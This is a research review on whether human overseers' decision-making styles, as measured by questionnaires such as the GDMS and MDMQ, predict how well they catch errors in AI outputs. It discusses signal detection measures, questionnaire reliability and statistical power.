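# Whether an overseer's decision-making style predicts how well they catch AI errors

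## Decision styles, and what it means to catch an AI error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. Doctors check draft notes and readings of scans, programmers check code, and labelers judge outputs so that developers can use the judgments to train or evaluate a model. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily. An overseer may overlook a fault, or may see it and fail to act on it.

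In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from drafts by a language model. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a passage describing a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

One miss by one doctor could have several explanations, of which inexperience is the most obvious. The doctor may also have skimmed the draft, or read the line, felt uneasy and let it stand because the draft looked finished and querying it would have taken time. When making decisions, some people usually deliberate, some follow hunches, some rely on others and some put the decision off. Psychologists call these habits decision-making styles and measure them with questionnaires. Few researchers have directly tested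 whether the scores predict who notices a flawed output, and the question is still open.

### The styles and the questionnaires

Most of the vocabulary for decision styles comes from two questionnaires. Scott and Bruce published the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) in 1995. It has five scales and 25 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire (MDMQ) has four scales, usually called patterns, and 22 statements with three possible answers each. The table paraphrases one sample statement per scale, taken from the UBC Sauder business school's summary, *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, and from *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders*.

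| Scale | The habit | A person with a high score would agree that they... |
|---|---|---|
| GDMS rational | Searches thoroughly and weighs the options logically | work through decisions in an orderly, logical way |
| GDMS intuitive | Relies on hunches and feelings | tend to go by intuition |
| GDMS dependent | Looks for advice and direction from others | seldom settle anything important before talking to other people |
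| GDMS avoidant | Postpones and avoids decisions | leave important decisions until something forces them |
| GDMS spontaneous | Wants to get the decision over with at once | usually decide on the spur of the moment |
| MDMQ vigilance | Evaluates alternatives carefully and without bias | like to collect plenty of information first |
| MDMQ hypervigilance | Decides in a rushed, anxious way | feel short of time whenever they have to decide |
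| MDMQ buckpassing | Leaves decisions to others | let someone else decide if someone else can |
| MDMQ procrastination | Delays decisions | are slow to act even after making up their minds |

Both questionnaires score each person on every scale rather than sorting people into types. A person can gather information carefully and still rely on a feeling to make the final decision.

The MDMQ grew out of a theory of decisional conflict, which holds that an important choice causes stress because the person fears both the possible losses and the blame. In this theory, the four patterns are ways of coping with that stress, and only vigilance tends to produce good decisions (Urieta, Aluja and colleagues, *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model*, 2021). Urieta and colleagues surveyed 1,562 Spanish adults and found that scores on the other three patterns correlated with one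 another at 0.41 to 0.47. People who pass the buck therefore also tend to delay and panic, so an apparent effect of buckpassing may partly be due to the other two patterns.

The two sets of scales overlap in meaning. Vigilance is close to the rational style, and procrastination is close to the avoidant style. Hypervigilant and spontaneous people both decide quickly, but hypervigilant people hurry to escape distress, while spontaneous people hurry to be done. The intuitive style has no counterpart in the MDMQ.

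Buckpassing is hard to match to a single GDMS style. It involves turning to other people, as the dependent style does, and getting out of deciding, as the avoidant style does. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences*, which used a Chinese version of the MDMQ, treats a high buckpassing score as a sign of an avoidant style. Yet someone who consults three colleagues and then makes the decision is dependent in the GDMS sense but is not buckpassing. These matches are based on the wording of the scales, so a result for buckpassing may not hold for the dependent style.

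### Habit, ability, attitude and state

Scott and Bruce thought of a style as a learned habit, less fixed than a personality trait. How consistently the questionnaires measure that habit is a separate question. A style also differs from three other things that could make one overseer better than another.

Ability is the most important of them. An ability test has right answers, whereas a style questionnaire asks people to describe themselves with statements like "I go by my intuition", which can't be marked right or wrong. An overseer can deliberate over a scan for half an hour and still not know what a small aneurysm looks like. Two measures are near the border between style and ability. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting first answer and correct it. Researchers measure it with problems that have right answers, so scores depend a good deal on ability. Need for cognition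 is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. It is self-reported and closer to a style.

Trust in AI is an attitude. A person who makes every decision rationally may think highly of AI or be suspicious of it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, a belief or feeling about a system, from reliance, the observable act of taking its advice. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. They argue that trust scores do not measure whether people rely on AI in the right cases.

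Temporary states such as tiredness, hurry or the shock of a recent failure may also affect how well people catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. Some of the agent's work contained silent defects, which are faults with no visible sign of trouble. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The counts are small, but lasting habits would not easily explain such a large change within minutes. The MDMQ is hard to classify as a measure of either temporary states or lasting traits. In the original theory, the situation helps to determine which pattern a person falls into, and time pressure pushes people towards hypervigilance. Newer work such as *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian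 decision-making styles* uses the same scores to measure something trait-like.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Overreliance means accepting a flawed output, and underreliance means rejecting a sound one. Overreliance lowers an overseer's catch rate, which is the share of flawed outputs that they reject or correct. Underreliance raises their false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that they reject.

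Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who rejected every output would have a catch rate of 100% and be useless. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore propose treating error detection as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks where people must pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how suspect it is. Flawed outputs seem more suspect than sound ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer rejects any output that seems more suspect than a certain threshold. The theory then describes the overseer by how far apart the two ranges are and where the threshold is.

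With a flawed output as the signal, the formulas are:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how well the person tells flawed outputs from sound ones. When d' is zero, the person rejects both equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, which reflects how readily the person rejects outputs in general. It is negative for someone who rejects readily and positive for someone who needs strong grounds to reject.

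Suppose that Anna and Ben each check 100 outputs, of which 10 are flawed. Both catch 8 of the 10. Anna also rejects 9 of the 90 sound outputs, a false alarm rate of 10%, while Ben rejects 36, a rate of 40%. Anna's sensitivity (d') is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and her c is about 0.22. Ben's z for false alarms is −0.25, so his d' is about 1.09 and his c is about −0.29. A manager who looked only at catches would rate them equal, but nearly half of Anna's rejections are justified (8 of 17), compared with fewer than one in five of Ben's (8 of 44). If Ben rejected fewer sound outputs, matching Anna's false alarm rate, and his sensitivity stayed the same, his catch rate would drop to about 43%.

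The sign of c depends on what a researcher counts as the signal, which varies between papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are themselves language models, uses the convention above. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count correct advice as the signal and following it as the hit, so a negative c describes someone who tends to accept advice. In their data, across ten datasets of human decisions with AI advice, people whose first judgment differed from the AI's adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Under the convention above, this is a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 66%, which give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. Under Berger and colleagues' convention, d' is the same and c is about +0.63. Under either convention, people who disagreed with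 the AI readily rejected its advice and were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

The distinction between sensitivity and the criterion matters for decision styles because different causes may affect each. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with various kinds of AI help or none. Their study used a third convention, in which the signal was the presence of the theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who worked alone. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. If a decision style did the opposite, shifting the criterion but not sensitivity, it would change how many errors overseers rejected without making them better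 at recognising errors.

All of these measures are imprecise when each participant sees only a few errors. A person whose true catch rate is 80% will, by chance, catch six or fewer of ten flawed outputs about one time in eight. An experiment that shows each participant a handful of errors can compare groups, but it gives only a rough estimate of any one person's skill, and it may miss a weak link between style and skill.

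### From looking to overruling

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Cues to a fault must be available, and the overseer must detect them, interpret them correctly, and be able and willing to act. Someone checking single outputs has to look at the output, read it, compare it with what they know, doubt it and overrule it. Each decision style could plausibly matter at a different step. The predictions below are inferred from the definitions of the styles, with evidence about the steps where it exists.

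Whether the overseer looks at the output at all is the step most easily taken for granted. *From authoring to editing*, which discusses AI systems that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, points out that human review protects patients only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens. It finds that the published evidence on these systems addresses neither condition. Avoidant overseers, or those who score as procrastinators on the MDMQ, seem most likely to skip or delay the review. The effect would depend on what happens to unreviewed outputs. If they go through by default, delay amounts to acceptance and the catch rate falls. If they wait for a signature, delay slows the work but lets no errors through, at least until a deadline pushes the overseer to sign without checking properly.

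The next step is reading, where the rational and spontaneous styles should differ. A spontaneous overseer is likely to judge from the first lines, which should reduce sensitivity. It is unclear which way this would move the criterion, because a quick judgment can be to accept or to reject. A rational overseer will probably read to the end. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more without typing. But time is a poor measure of careful reading. An overseer may keep an answer on the screen for four minutes and still miss the error, or may spend extra time only because something already looked odd.

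Comparing the AI's output with one's own knowledge takes the most work. Most participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), who oversaw an AI that graded students' tests, began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. Some groups later proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as tests with zero or full marks. A rational or vigilant person would probably favour the full comparison, which is thorough but may leave the last tests unchecked when there are hundreds. It also cannot supply knowledge the overseer lacks. Omissions are especially hard to catch because, as *For the record* points out in a review of AI-drafted clinical records, the reader has to recognise what is absent. Careful reading will not reveal an omission to someone who would have left out the same item. When the six physicians wrote the discharge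 notes for the omission cases by hand, 21 of 36 notes lacked the same item that the AI had dropped.

An intuitive style could help an overseer doubt the AI when it is wrong. An expert who has seen thousands of scans may sense that a finding is wrong before being able to explain why, and may catch an error that a slow, methodical novice misses. Relying on intuition could harm a novice, whose sense that a finding is right may come from little more than its fluent wording. Studies of experience lend this some support. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. But experience does not always protect readers this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram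 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both studies grouped readers by experience, so neither tests intuition as a style. A fair test would measure style and expertise together and look for an interaction, because opposite effects in experts and novices could cancel out in an overall average.

An overseer who doubts an output may still let it pass. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* had radiology residents categorise breast images and choose how to manage each patient, with an AI risk estimate that was sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents categorised the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied. The opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right management, occurred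 in only 4.3% of evaluations. Buckpassing should cause errors when the overseer moves from judging to acting, if they treat the AI as someone to leave decisions to. Hypervigilance could work in either direction. An anxious overseer might accept the AI's answer to end the tension, or reject anything slightly suspect for fear of blame. Accepting would raise c and rejecting would lower it.

Predictions differ most for the dependent style. One is that dependent people, who look for advice, will treat the AI's output as advice, defer to it and catch few errors. The other is that they will ask a colleague, who will find the error. Which prediction is right may depend on whether they see the AI as an adviser and whether a colleague is available. An experiment in which each participant works alone at a screen rules out the second outcome.

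Even when a colleague is available, the benefit is uncertain. Berger and colleagues simulated a setup in which a person and an AI judge a case independently, and a second person, also without AI advice, breaks any tie. This was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate overall, depending on the dataset, than giving people the AI's advice directly. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In such cases, people who received the wrong advice directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. On those figures, if a dependent overseer correctly spotted an error and asked a colleague for an independent judgment, the colleague would have agreed with the overseer slightly less than half the time.

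## How reliable the decision-style questionnaires are

Researchers can test predictions about dependent or spontaneous overseers only if a questionnaire can identify such people. The statements on each scale should all reflect the same habit, and someone who retakes the questionnaire a few weeks later should get a similar score. Psychologists call both properties reliability. Even a reliable questionnaire can give an inaccurate score, because people who misjudge their own habits may do so every time they answer.

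Most of the evidence concerns the General Decision-Making Style scale (GDMS), which Alacreu-Crespo, Fuentes and colleagues describe as the most widely used questionnaire of its kind (*Spanish validation of General Decision-Making Style scale*, 2019).

### Building and checking the GDMS

Scott and Bruce (1995), in *Decision-Making Style*, began with four styles from earlier theory (rational, intuitive, dependent and avoidant) and wrote statements for each. They tried the statements on 1,441 men in the military, 189 engineers, and two groups of 84 and 229 students. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. A fifth group, about deciding on the spot, appeared in the data and became the spontaneous scale. The finished questionnaire has five statements per scale, although UBC Sauder notes that the 1995 article omitted one of the rational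 ones.

The usual measure of whether a scale's statements belong together is Cronbach's alpha. When the statements vary about equally, it is approximately

alpha = k × m / (1 + (k − 1) × m)

where k is the number of statements and m is the average correlation between them. Five statements with an average correlation of 0.44 give an alpha of about 0.80. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as the minimum for research use. Scott and Bruce obtained alphas from 0.68 to 0.94, and later studies mostly fall inside that range. Bavoľár and Orosová (2015), in *Decision-making styles and their associations with decision-making competencies and mental health*, tested 427 Slovak students. Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues tested two groups of Spanish students, 661 people in all, and 137 of them answered again after eight weeks.

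| GDMS scale | Alpha, Slovak students | Alpha, Spanish students | Agreement after eight weeks, Spanish students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Intuitive | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Dependent | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Avoidant | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Spontaneous | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The scales are also reliable outside student samples. In *A cross-sectional survey assessing factors associated with reading cancer screening information*, interviewers read the statements aloud and the alphas were 0.72 to 0.80. The avoidant scale is the most consistent in both student samples. The rational scale, which an employer of overseers would probably care about most, is the least consistent or close to it in both.

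Whether the 25 statements form five groups is less certain. Loo (2000), in *A psychometric evaluation of the General Decision-Making Style Inventory*, gave the questionnaire to 223 management undergraduates and judged that the results supported it. Spicer and Sadler-Smith reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with two samples of 200 British business students. A stricter method, confirmatory factor analysis, fixes the five groups in advance and calculates how well they reproduce the correlations in the data. On the CFI, a common index of fit, values above 0.90 count as acceptable and values above 0.95 as good, but the Slovak data reached only 0.871. When Bavoľár and Orosová ran an analysis without fixing the groups in advance, they still found five that nearly matched the original scales.

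The Spanish version reached 0.962, but only after the researchers removed three statements. They dropped one, "When making decisions, I do what seems natural at the moment", before collecting any data. It belongs to the spontaneous scale, but people who score high on the intuitive scale tend to agree with it too. Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues list problem statements from 11 earlier studies, and this one was a problem in nine of them. The other two came from the intuitive scale and were about a decision feeling right. The remaining intuitive statements are about the hunches that lead to a decision, which may be why these two did not fit.

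Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues compared a model in which the five styles were unrelated (CFI 0.913) with one that let them correlate (CFI 0.962), and preferred the second. But the degrees of freedom show that the first model covered 24 statements and the second only 22, so part of the better fit may come from dropping the two weak intuitive statements.

Researchers tested a German version of the GDMS, adapted for medical decisions, on two groups of patients. According to the same list, this version had problem statements on all five scales, including every statement on the spontaneous scale. A version reworded for AI oversight, with each statement beginning "When I check an AI's answer", would need its own reliability study.

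### Overlap between scales and differences between groups

The styles overlap. In the Spanish data, spontaneous scores correlated at 0.46 with intuitive scores and at −0.46 with rational ones. The correlation between the dependent and avoidant scales was 0.22 in Spain, 0.35 among the 808 people in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, and 0.50 among the 1,282 people in *Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening*. As with the MDMQ patterns, an effect that appears to come from one style may partly come from another, and researchers can separate the two only by measuring both.

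Comparing groups is also difficult because the same answer may mean different things to different people. If women and men with the same habit of seeking advice chose different answers to a statement about it, a gap in their average scores would not be evidence that they differ in advice-seeking. Psychologists therefore test for measurement invariance by fitting the same model to both groups, forcing more and more of its parts to be equal between the groups, and checking whether the fit gets worse.

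Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test whether the General Decision-Making Style scale (GDMS) works equally well for men and women, and they concluded that it does. The comparative fit index (CFI), a measure of how well a model fits the data, changed by no more than 0.002 at any step, well within the usual limit of 0.01. A more sensitive test did detect some difference once they required each statement to have the same starting point for both sexes, but they gave it less weight because of its known limitations. Women scored slightly higher on the dependent scale (3.58 against 3.45 out of 5) and men on the spontaneous scale (2.70 against 2.47).

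An earlier study had found the English and French versions equivalent. Less is known about the effect of age, since most of the validation samples were students, and Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues recommend testing it. A questionnaire that works for 21-year-olds in Valencia may not work in the same way for senior radiologists. Employers who recruit labelers in several countries face a similar problem. Çetin and Launer (2026) tested a different questionnaire, on rational and intuitive decision-making, in several countries. Its structure was similar across countries, with minor variations, but average styles differed between national samples. A single cut-off score would therefore admit more people from some countries than from others, whether or not they were better at the work.

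### Stability over weeks and within minutes

If a style is a learned habit, scores should be fairly steady over time. Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues found only one earlier study that had tested this. In that study, Spicer and Sadler-Smith had 82 students answer twice, four weeks apart, and found acceptable stability on every scale. The Spanish retest had a longer interval and a larger sample. It used the intraclass correlation, which falls if people's ranking changes or if everyone's scores shift together. The coefficients ranged from 0.77 for the rational scale to 0.86 for the avoidant scale.

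Those figures may slightly overstate the questionnaire's reliability. Only 38% of the students returned for the second round, although their initial styles did not differ from those of the students who did not return. The paper also does not specify whether the coefficients describe a single score or the average of a person's two scores, which would be more reliable. If they describe averages, the figures for a single score would be between about 0.63 and 0.75.

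The published retest evidence on the GDMS seems to cover no more than two months, which is short for an employer who tests people once and then relies on the result for years. Studies of similar questionnaires are mildly encouraging. *VIEW*, a review of a questionnaire on problem-solving style, reports retest correlations of 0.74 and 0.83 on two of its scales for 52 adults over 12 months. Measures of performance are often less stable. *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg* reports that few if any laboratory tasks that measure decision-making meet the clinical guideline of 0.75 for retest reliability.

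In *Decision-Making Styles and Models of Decision-Making*, Bedwell (2025) writes that people may move between GDMS styles or have a primary and a secondary one. Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues likewise describe styles as a surface-level part of personality, somewhat stable but adaptable to the situation.

Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, give an example of what looks like a rapid change. They studied whether people and AI agents make similar judgments without communicating. Their 241 participants first answered a short set of GDMS statements. They then placed ideas on a line between two opposites, such as bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling", aiming for the spot a like-minded person would choose. Afterwards they answered questions about how they had decided. The whole session typically took 12 minutes.

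On the five-point scale, intuitive scores rose by 0.58 between the two sets of questions and avoidant scores fell by 0.53. Spontaneous scores rose by 0.25, dependent scores fell by 0.22, and rational scores barely changed. In the Spanish retest, the average intuitive score rose by only 0.01 over eight weeks.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of this contrast. The Spanish students answered the same statements twice, but Li and colleagues caution that some of their later items differed from the earlier ones. The later "avoidant" item was about time pressure, and the "dependent" item was about relying on cues in the task, not on other people. They interpret the changes as describing how participants thought they had approached the task. A usually methodical person could truthfully report relying on intuition in a guessing game with no right answers.

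Participants did not check any AI outputs, so the study cannot show whether oversight changes people's styles. But it suggests that how people say they generally make decisions may be a poor guide to how they will approach a particular task. Researchers could ask overseers about both their usual habits and the session they have just finished, and see which answers better predict the catch rate.

### Rational and intuitive: one dimension or two

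For decades researchers disagreed about whether the rational and intuitive styles are opposite ends of a single scale or separate. On a single scale, one score is enough, because a person who becomes more intuitive must become less rational. If the styles are separate, someone can be high or low on both.

*Meta‐analytic Investigations of the Relation Between Intuition and Analysis (2015)* pooled 80 samples with 27,501 people and found no correlation between intuition and analysis. A second analysis, which combined scales from different questionnaires (511 people), gave the same result. The rational and intuitive scales of the GDMS also showed little correlation, at −0.07 in the Spanish data, −0.06 in the colorectal screening study and 0.18 in the study of decision regret. Kornilova (2024), in *Общие стили принятия решений*, also found the two scales unrelated in a Russian version. These values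 are all far from the strong negative correlation expected if intuition and analysis were opposite ends of a single scale.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which raises the correlation between any two scales worded in the same direction. This could hide a mild opposition between the styles, but probably not a strong one. A correlation across people also doesn't show what happens within a single decision. An overseer with 20 seconds for each output may have to choose between analysis and a first impression, even if they are good at both.

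Researchers studying oversight should therefore record both scores. Sorting overseers into "rational" and "intuitive" types would group people who use both styles heavily with people who use neither much, because the difference between the two scores is small in each case.

The 2015 meta-analysis also concluded that different measures of rationality are not interchangeable. In the Spanish study, Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues had 300 students complete another questionnaire, the Rational-Experiential Inventory, which asks how good people are at rational and intuitive thinking and how much they like each. The intuitive scales of the two questionnaires correlated at 0.64, but the rational scales correlated at only 0.24, so many students who score as highly rational on one would have unremarkable scores on the other. A result for "rational" overseers may therefore depend on which questionnaire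 the researchers used.

### Newer questionnaires

*The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale* (Hamilton, Shih and Mohammed, 2016) presents the Decision Styles Scale, a set of five rational and five intuitive statements meant to fix problems in older measures. In five samples, the statements divided clearly into these two groups, and each group had high internal consistency.

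A scale may be very consistent only because its statements repeat one another. *Using Ultra-Abridged Individual Difference Scales for Personalization in Digital Mental Health* found a reliability of 0.88 for the five intuitive statements and also for just two of them. This overlap lets a researcher with little time use fewer statements, but it also means that the extra statements add little information about the person.

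The new scale also divides the styles differently. UBC Sauder's *Decision Styles Scale (DSS)* page defines the intuitive style as a quick process based on hunches, and its statements for that style include following one's initial hunch and relying on first impressions. The GDMS treats speed as a separate, spontaneous style. The difference matters for overseers because a radiologist who studies a scan for five minutes and then trusts a feeling is intuitive but not spontaneous in GDMS terms, and might agree or disagree with the DSS's intuitive statements.

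The Decision Styles Scale has no dependent or avoidant statements either. It is shorter and tidier than the GDMS, but researchers cannot use it on its own to test whether people who rely on others also rely on AI.

The 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire has a different aim. Its developers gathered 265 statements from 15 questionnaires, including the GDMS, and gave random selections of them to 774 people along with a test of cognitive reflection. They kept the statements whose answers correlated at least moderately with the test, and after five more studies with 1,196 people they had 24 statements in four groups:

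- Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to change one's beliefs when the evidence goes against them.
- Close-minded thinking is the view that truth is black and white.
- Preference for intuitive thinking is trust in hunches and gut feelings.
- Preference for effortful thinking is much the same as need for cognition.

The four groups correlate moderately with one another but are distinct enough to predict different things. Actively open-minded thinking seems especially relevant to oversight. An overseer who enjoys hard thinking might use it to find reasons why the AI's answer is correct, while an open-minded one should be more willing to abandon a first impression that the answer is correct. The match with cognitive reflection is weaker evidence than it appears, however, because the developers chose the statements for that match. Like the Decision Styles Scale, this questionnaire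 does not measure dependence or avoidance.

### Whether people answer accurately

All of these questionnaires depend on people describing themselves correctly. People may describe themselves incorrectly because some answers look better than others, because they don't know their own habits, or because they want a job.

Psychologists often measure the wish to look good with the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which asks about virtues so demanding that few people could honestly claim them all. Thunholm gave Swedish military officers both this scale and the GDMS. According to UBC Sauder's summary, officers who presented themselves in a flattering light scored somewhat higher on the rational scale (a correlation of 0.20) and somewhat lower on the spontaneous (−0.18), avoidant (−0.15) and intuitive (−0.15) scales. These effects are small, but all are in the direction one would expect if "rational" sounds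 like praise. Loo's students also took the Marlowe–Crowne scale, and Alacreu-Crespo and colleagues list no link with it in their summary of that study.

People rarely describe themselves as irrational or evasive. In the colorectal screening study, 86% scored at or above the midpoint of the rational scale, and only 6% did so on the avoidant scale. Some of these self-descriptions may be accurate, but a researcher who wanted to compare avoidant overseers with the rest would need to test many people to find enough avoidant ones.

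Poor self-knowledge is harder to detect, because it doesn't necessarily lower alpha or retest figures. A person who decides hastily and then thinks up good reasons may sincerely remember weighing the options. Answers also depend on whom people compare themselves with. A surgeon who compares herself with other surgeons may call herself slow and cautious, while her friends outside medicine find her decisive.

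The wording of the GDMS adds to the difficulty because it introduces its statements as descriptions of how people make *important* decisions. Someone may think of buying a house or changing jobs and answer accurately that they look into every option. But they may not consider approving their sixtieth AI-drafted summary of the afternoon an important decision.

Faking is a more serious concern when the answers decide who gets work. The Decision Styles Scale asks people to describe themselves "as honestly as possible" and as they are now, not as they would like to be, according to UBC Sauder's *Rational and intuitive decision style scale items*. Job applicants have more reason to ignore that request than anonymous volunteers do, and they can easily guess that an employer looking for careful checkers wants them to agree with "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way".

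Small exaggerations would be enough to change how job applicants rank. In the colorectal screening study, the average rational score was 18.3 out of 25, with a standard deviation of 2.7. An average person who raised each of the five answers by one point would score 23.3, which is higher than about 97% of the sample if scores are roughly normally distributed. An employer who hired only the top few percent would then be selecting partly for a willingness to exaggerate, which is undesirable in someone whose job is to report errors. Reliability figures from anonymous volunteers are therefore a weak basis for using the same questionnaire in hiring.

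### How unreliable scores hide a real link

Even when everyone answers honestly, random error in the scores weakens any correlation between style and error detection. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the standard formula for this weakening, called attenuation, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of detection score)

The true r is the correlation that perfect measures would show. Reliability ranges from 0, when scores are entirely random error, to 1, when they contain none.

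Suppose the true correlation between a style and error detection is 0.20, about the size of the links between some GDMS scales and tests of general decision-making competence. Suppose also that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, in line with the figures above. The detection score is much less reliable, because a person's result on a single flawed output is weak evidence of their general skill. It is reasonable to assume a reliability of 0.10 for one output, which means that catching one error correlates at only 0.10 with catching another.

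Adding flawed outputs helps, because luck averages out. The reliability of a score based on n of them is

n × 0.10 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.10)

which is the alpha formula again, with flawed outputs in place of statements. For four flawed outputs it gives 0.4 / 1.3, or 0.31. The observed correlation is then 0.20 × √(0.80 × 0.31), or about 0.10. For 40 flawed outputs the reliability is 4 / 4.9, or 0.82, and the observed correlation is about 0.16.

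Detecting weaker correlations requires larger experiments. The last column below gives the number of participants needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

| Flawed outputs per person | Reliability of detection score | Observed correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.10 | about 780 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.13 | about 460 |
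| 40 | 0.82 | 0.16 | about 300 |
| Perfect measures of both | 1.00 | 0.20 | about 190 |

Researchers who want to know whether decision-making style matters would gain more from a better test of error detection than from a better style questionnaire. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.63, the lowest estimate for a single GDMS score, an experiment with 40 flawed outputs would need about 380 people instead of 300. Cutting the flawed outputs from 40 to four would increase the number of people needed by far more.

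Showing each person more flawed outputs means more checking, though. If one output in ten is flawed, a person has to check 400 outputs to meet 40 errors. Three hundred people would make 120,000 checks in total, compared with about 31,000 for 780 people who each met four errors. A researcher with access to a large online panel might choose many people and few errors each. Someone studying radiologists, who are scarce and expensive, would have to use fewer people and more errors each. An employer who wants to judge individuals also needs many errors per person, because a score with a reliability of 0.31 is mostly noise however many other people take the test.

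The formula corrects only for random error. If people answer the GDMS with house purchases in mind, or exaggerate to get a job, the questionnaire is measuring something else, and adding participants will not fix that.

Given these figures, an experiment with 100 participants and four flawed outputs each would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 between style and error detection. A null result from a study of that size is therefore weak evidence that style makes no difference.

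## Decision style and decision quality in tasks without AI

Researchers have studied how decision styles relate to answers to reasoning problems, job performance, colleagues' opinions and the ability to spot fraudulent emails. These studies involve far more people than the research on AI oversight. Most of the links are small and depend on the style and the task.

### Reflective and intuitive styles

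Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies, cover the reflective style (roughly the rational style of the GDMS) and the intuitive style. In *Thinking Styles and Decision Making*, Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues (2016) combined 89 samples totaling 17,704 people, with an average age of 25. Reflective style correlated at 0.11, and intuitive style at −0.09, with giving "normatively correct" answers, meaning those that logic, probability theory or the rules of a task prescribe.

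Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that go with differences in the other. For 0.11 that share is about 1%. If both measures are normally distributed, the chance that someone above the median in style is also above the median in performance is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which comes to 53.5% when r is 0.11, compared with 50% if style made no difference. An employer who picked the more reflective half of 200 applicants would get 53 or 54 above-average performers instead of 50. Or suppose that overseers catch 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the same correlation held for catching errors, an overseer one standard deviation more reflective than average would be expected to catch just under 72%.

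In *The relations of reflective and intuitive thinking styles with task performance*, Alaybek, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined 113 results from 71 samples, 11,713 people in all. Job performance correlated 0.213 with reflective style and 0.051 with intuitive style. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.213 raises the chance of above-median performance to about 57%.

Part of the gap between 0.11 and 0.213 arises because Alaybek and colleagues corrected their figures for unreliable measurement. Suppose the style questionnaires had a reliability of 0.80 and the performance ratings 0.50. The uncorrected correlation would then be 0.213 × √(0.80 × 0.50), or about 0.13, which is close to the 0.11 that Phillips and colleagues found. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between questionnaire scores and true performance, the one relevant to an employer using the questionnaire, would be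 about 0.19.

The outcomes also differ. A reasoning problem takes minutes and has one right answer, while performance at work builds up over months and benefits from habits such as preparing and double-checking. This difference may also explain why intuition had a slightly negative link in one meta-analysis and a slightly positive one in the other. Psychologists design many reasoning problems so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, while first impressions in ordinary work are less consistently wrong.

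The correlations varied a good deal around the averages. Phillips and colleagues found the strongest effects, up to 0.29, where the task suited the style in theory, such as when a person who likes to analyse worked on a problem that calls for analysis. For some specific tasks the correlation reached 0.35. The correlations also varied with age and the type of questionnaire. In the work data, the links with reflective and intuitive style were both stronger in complex jobs, and the link with reflective style was also stronger in jobs that require creativity.

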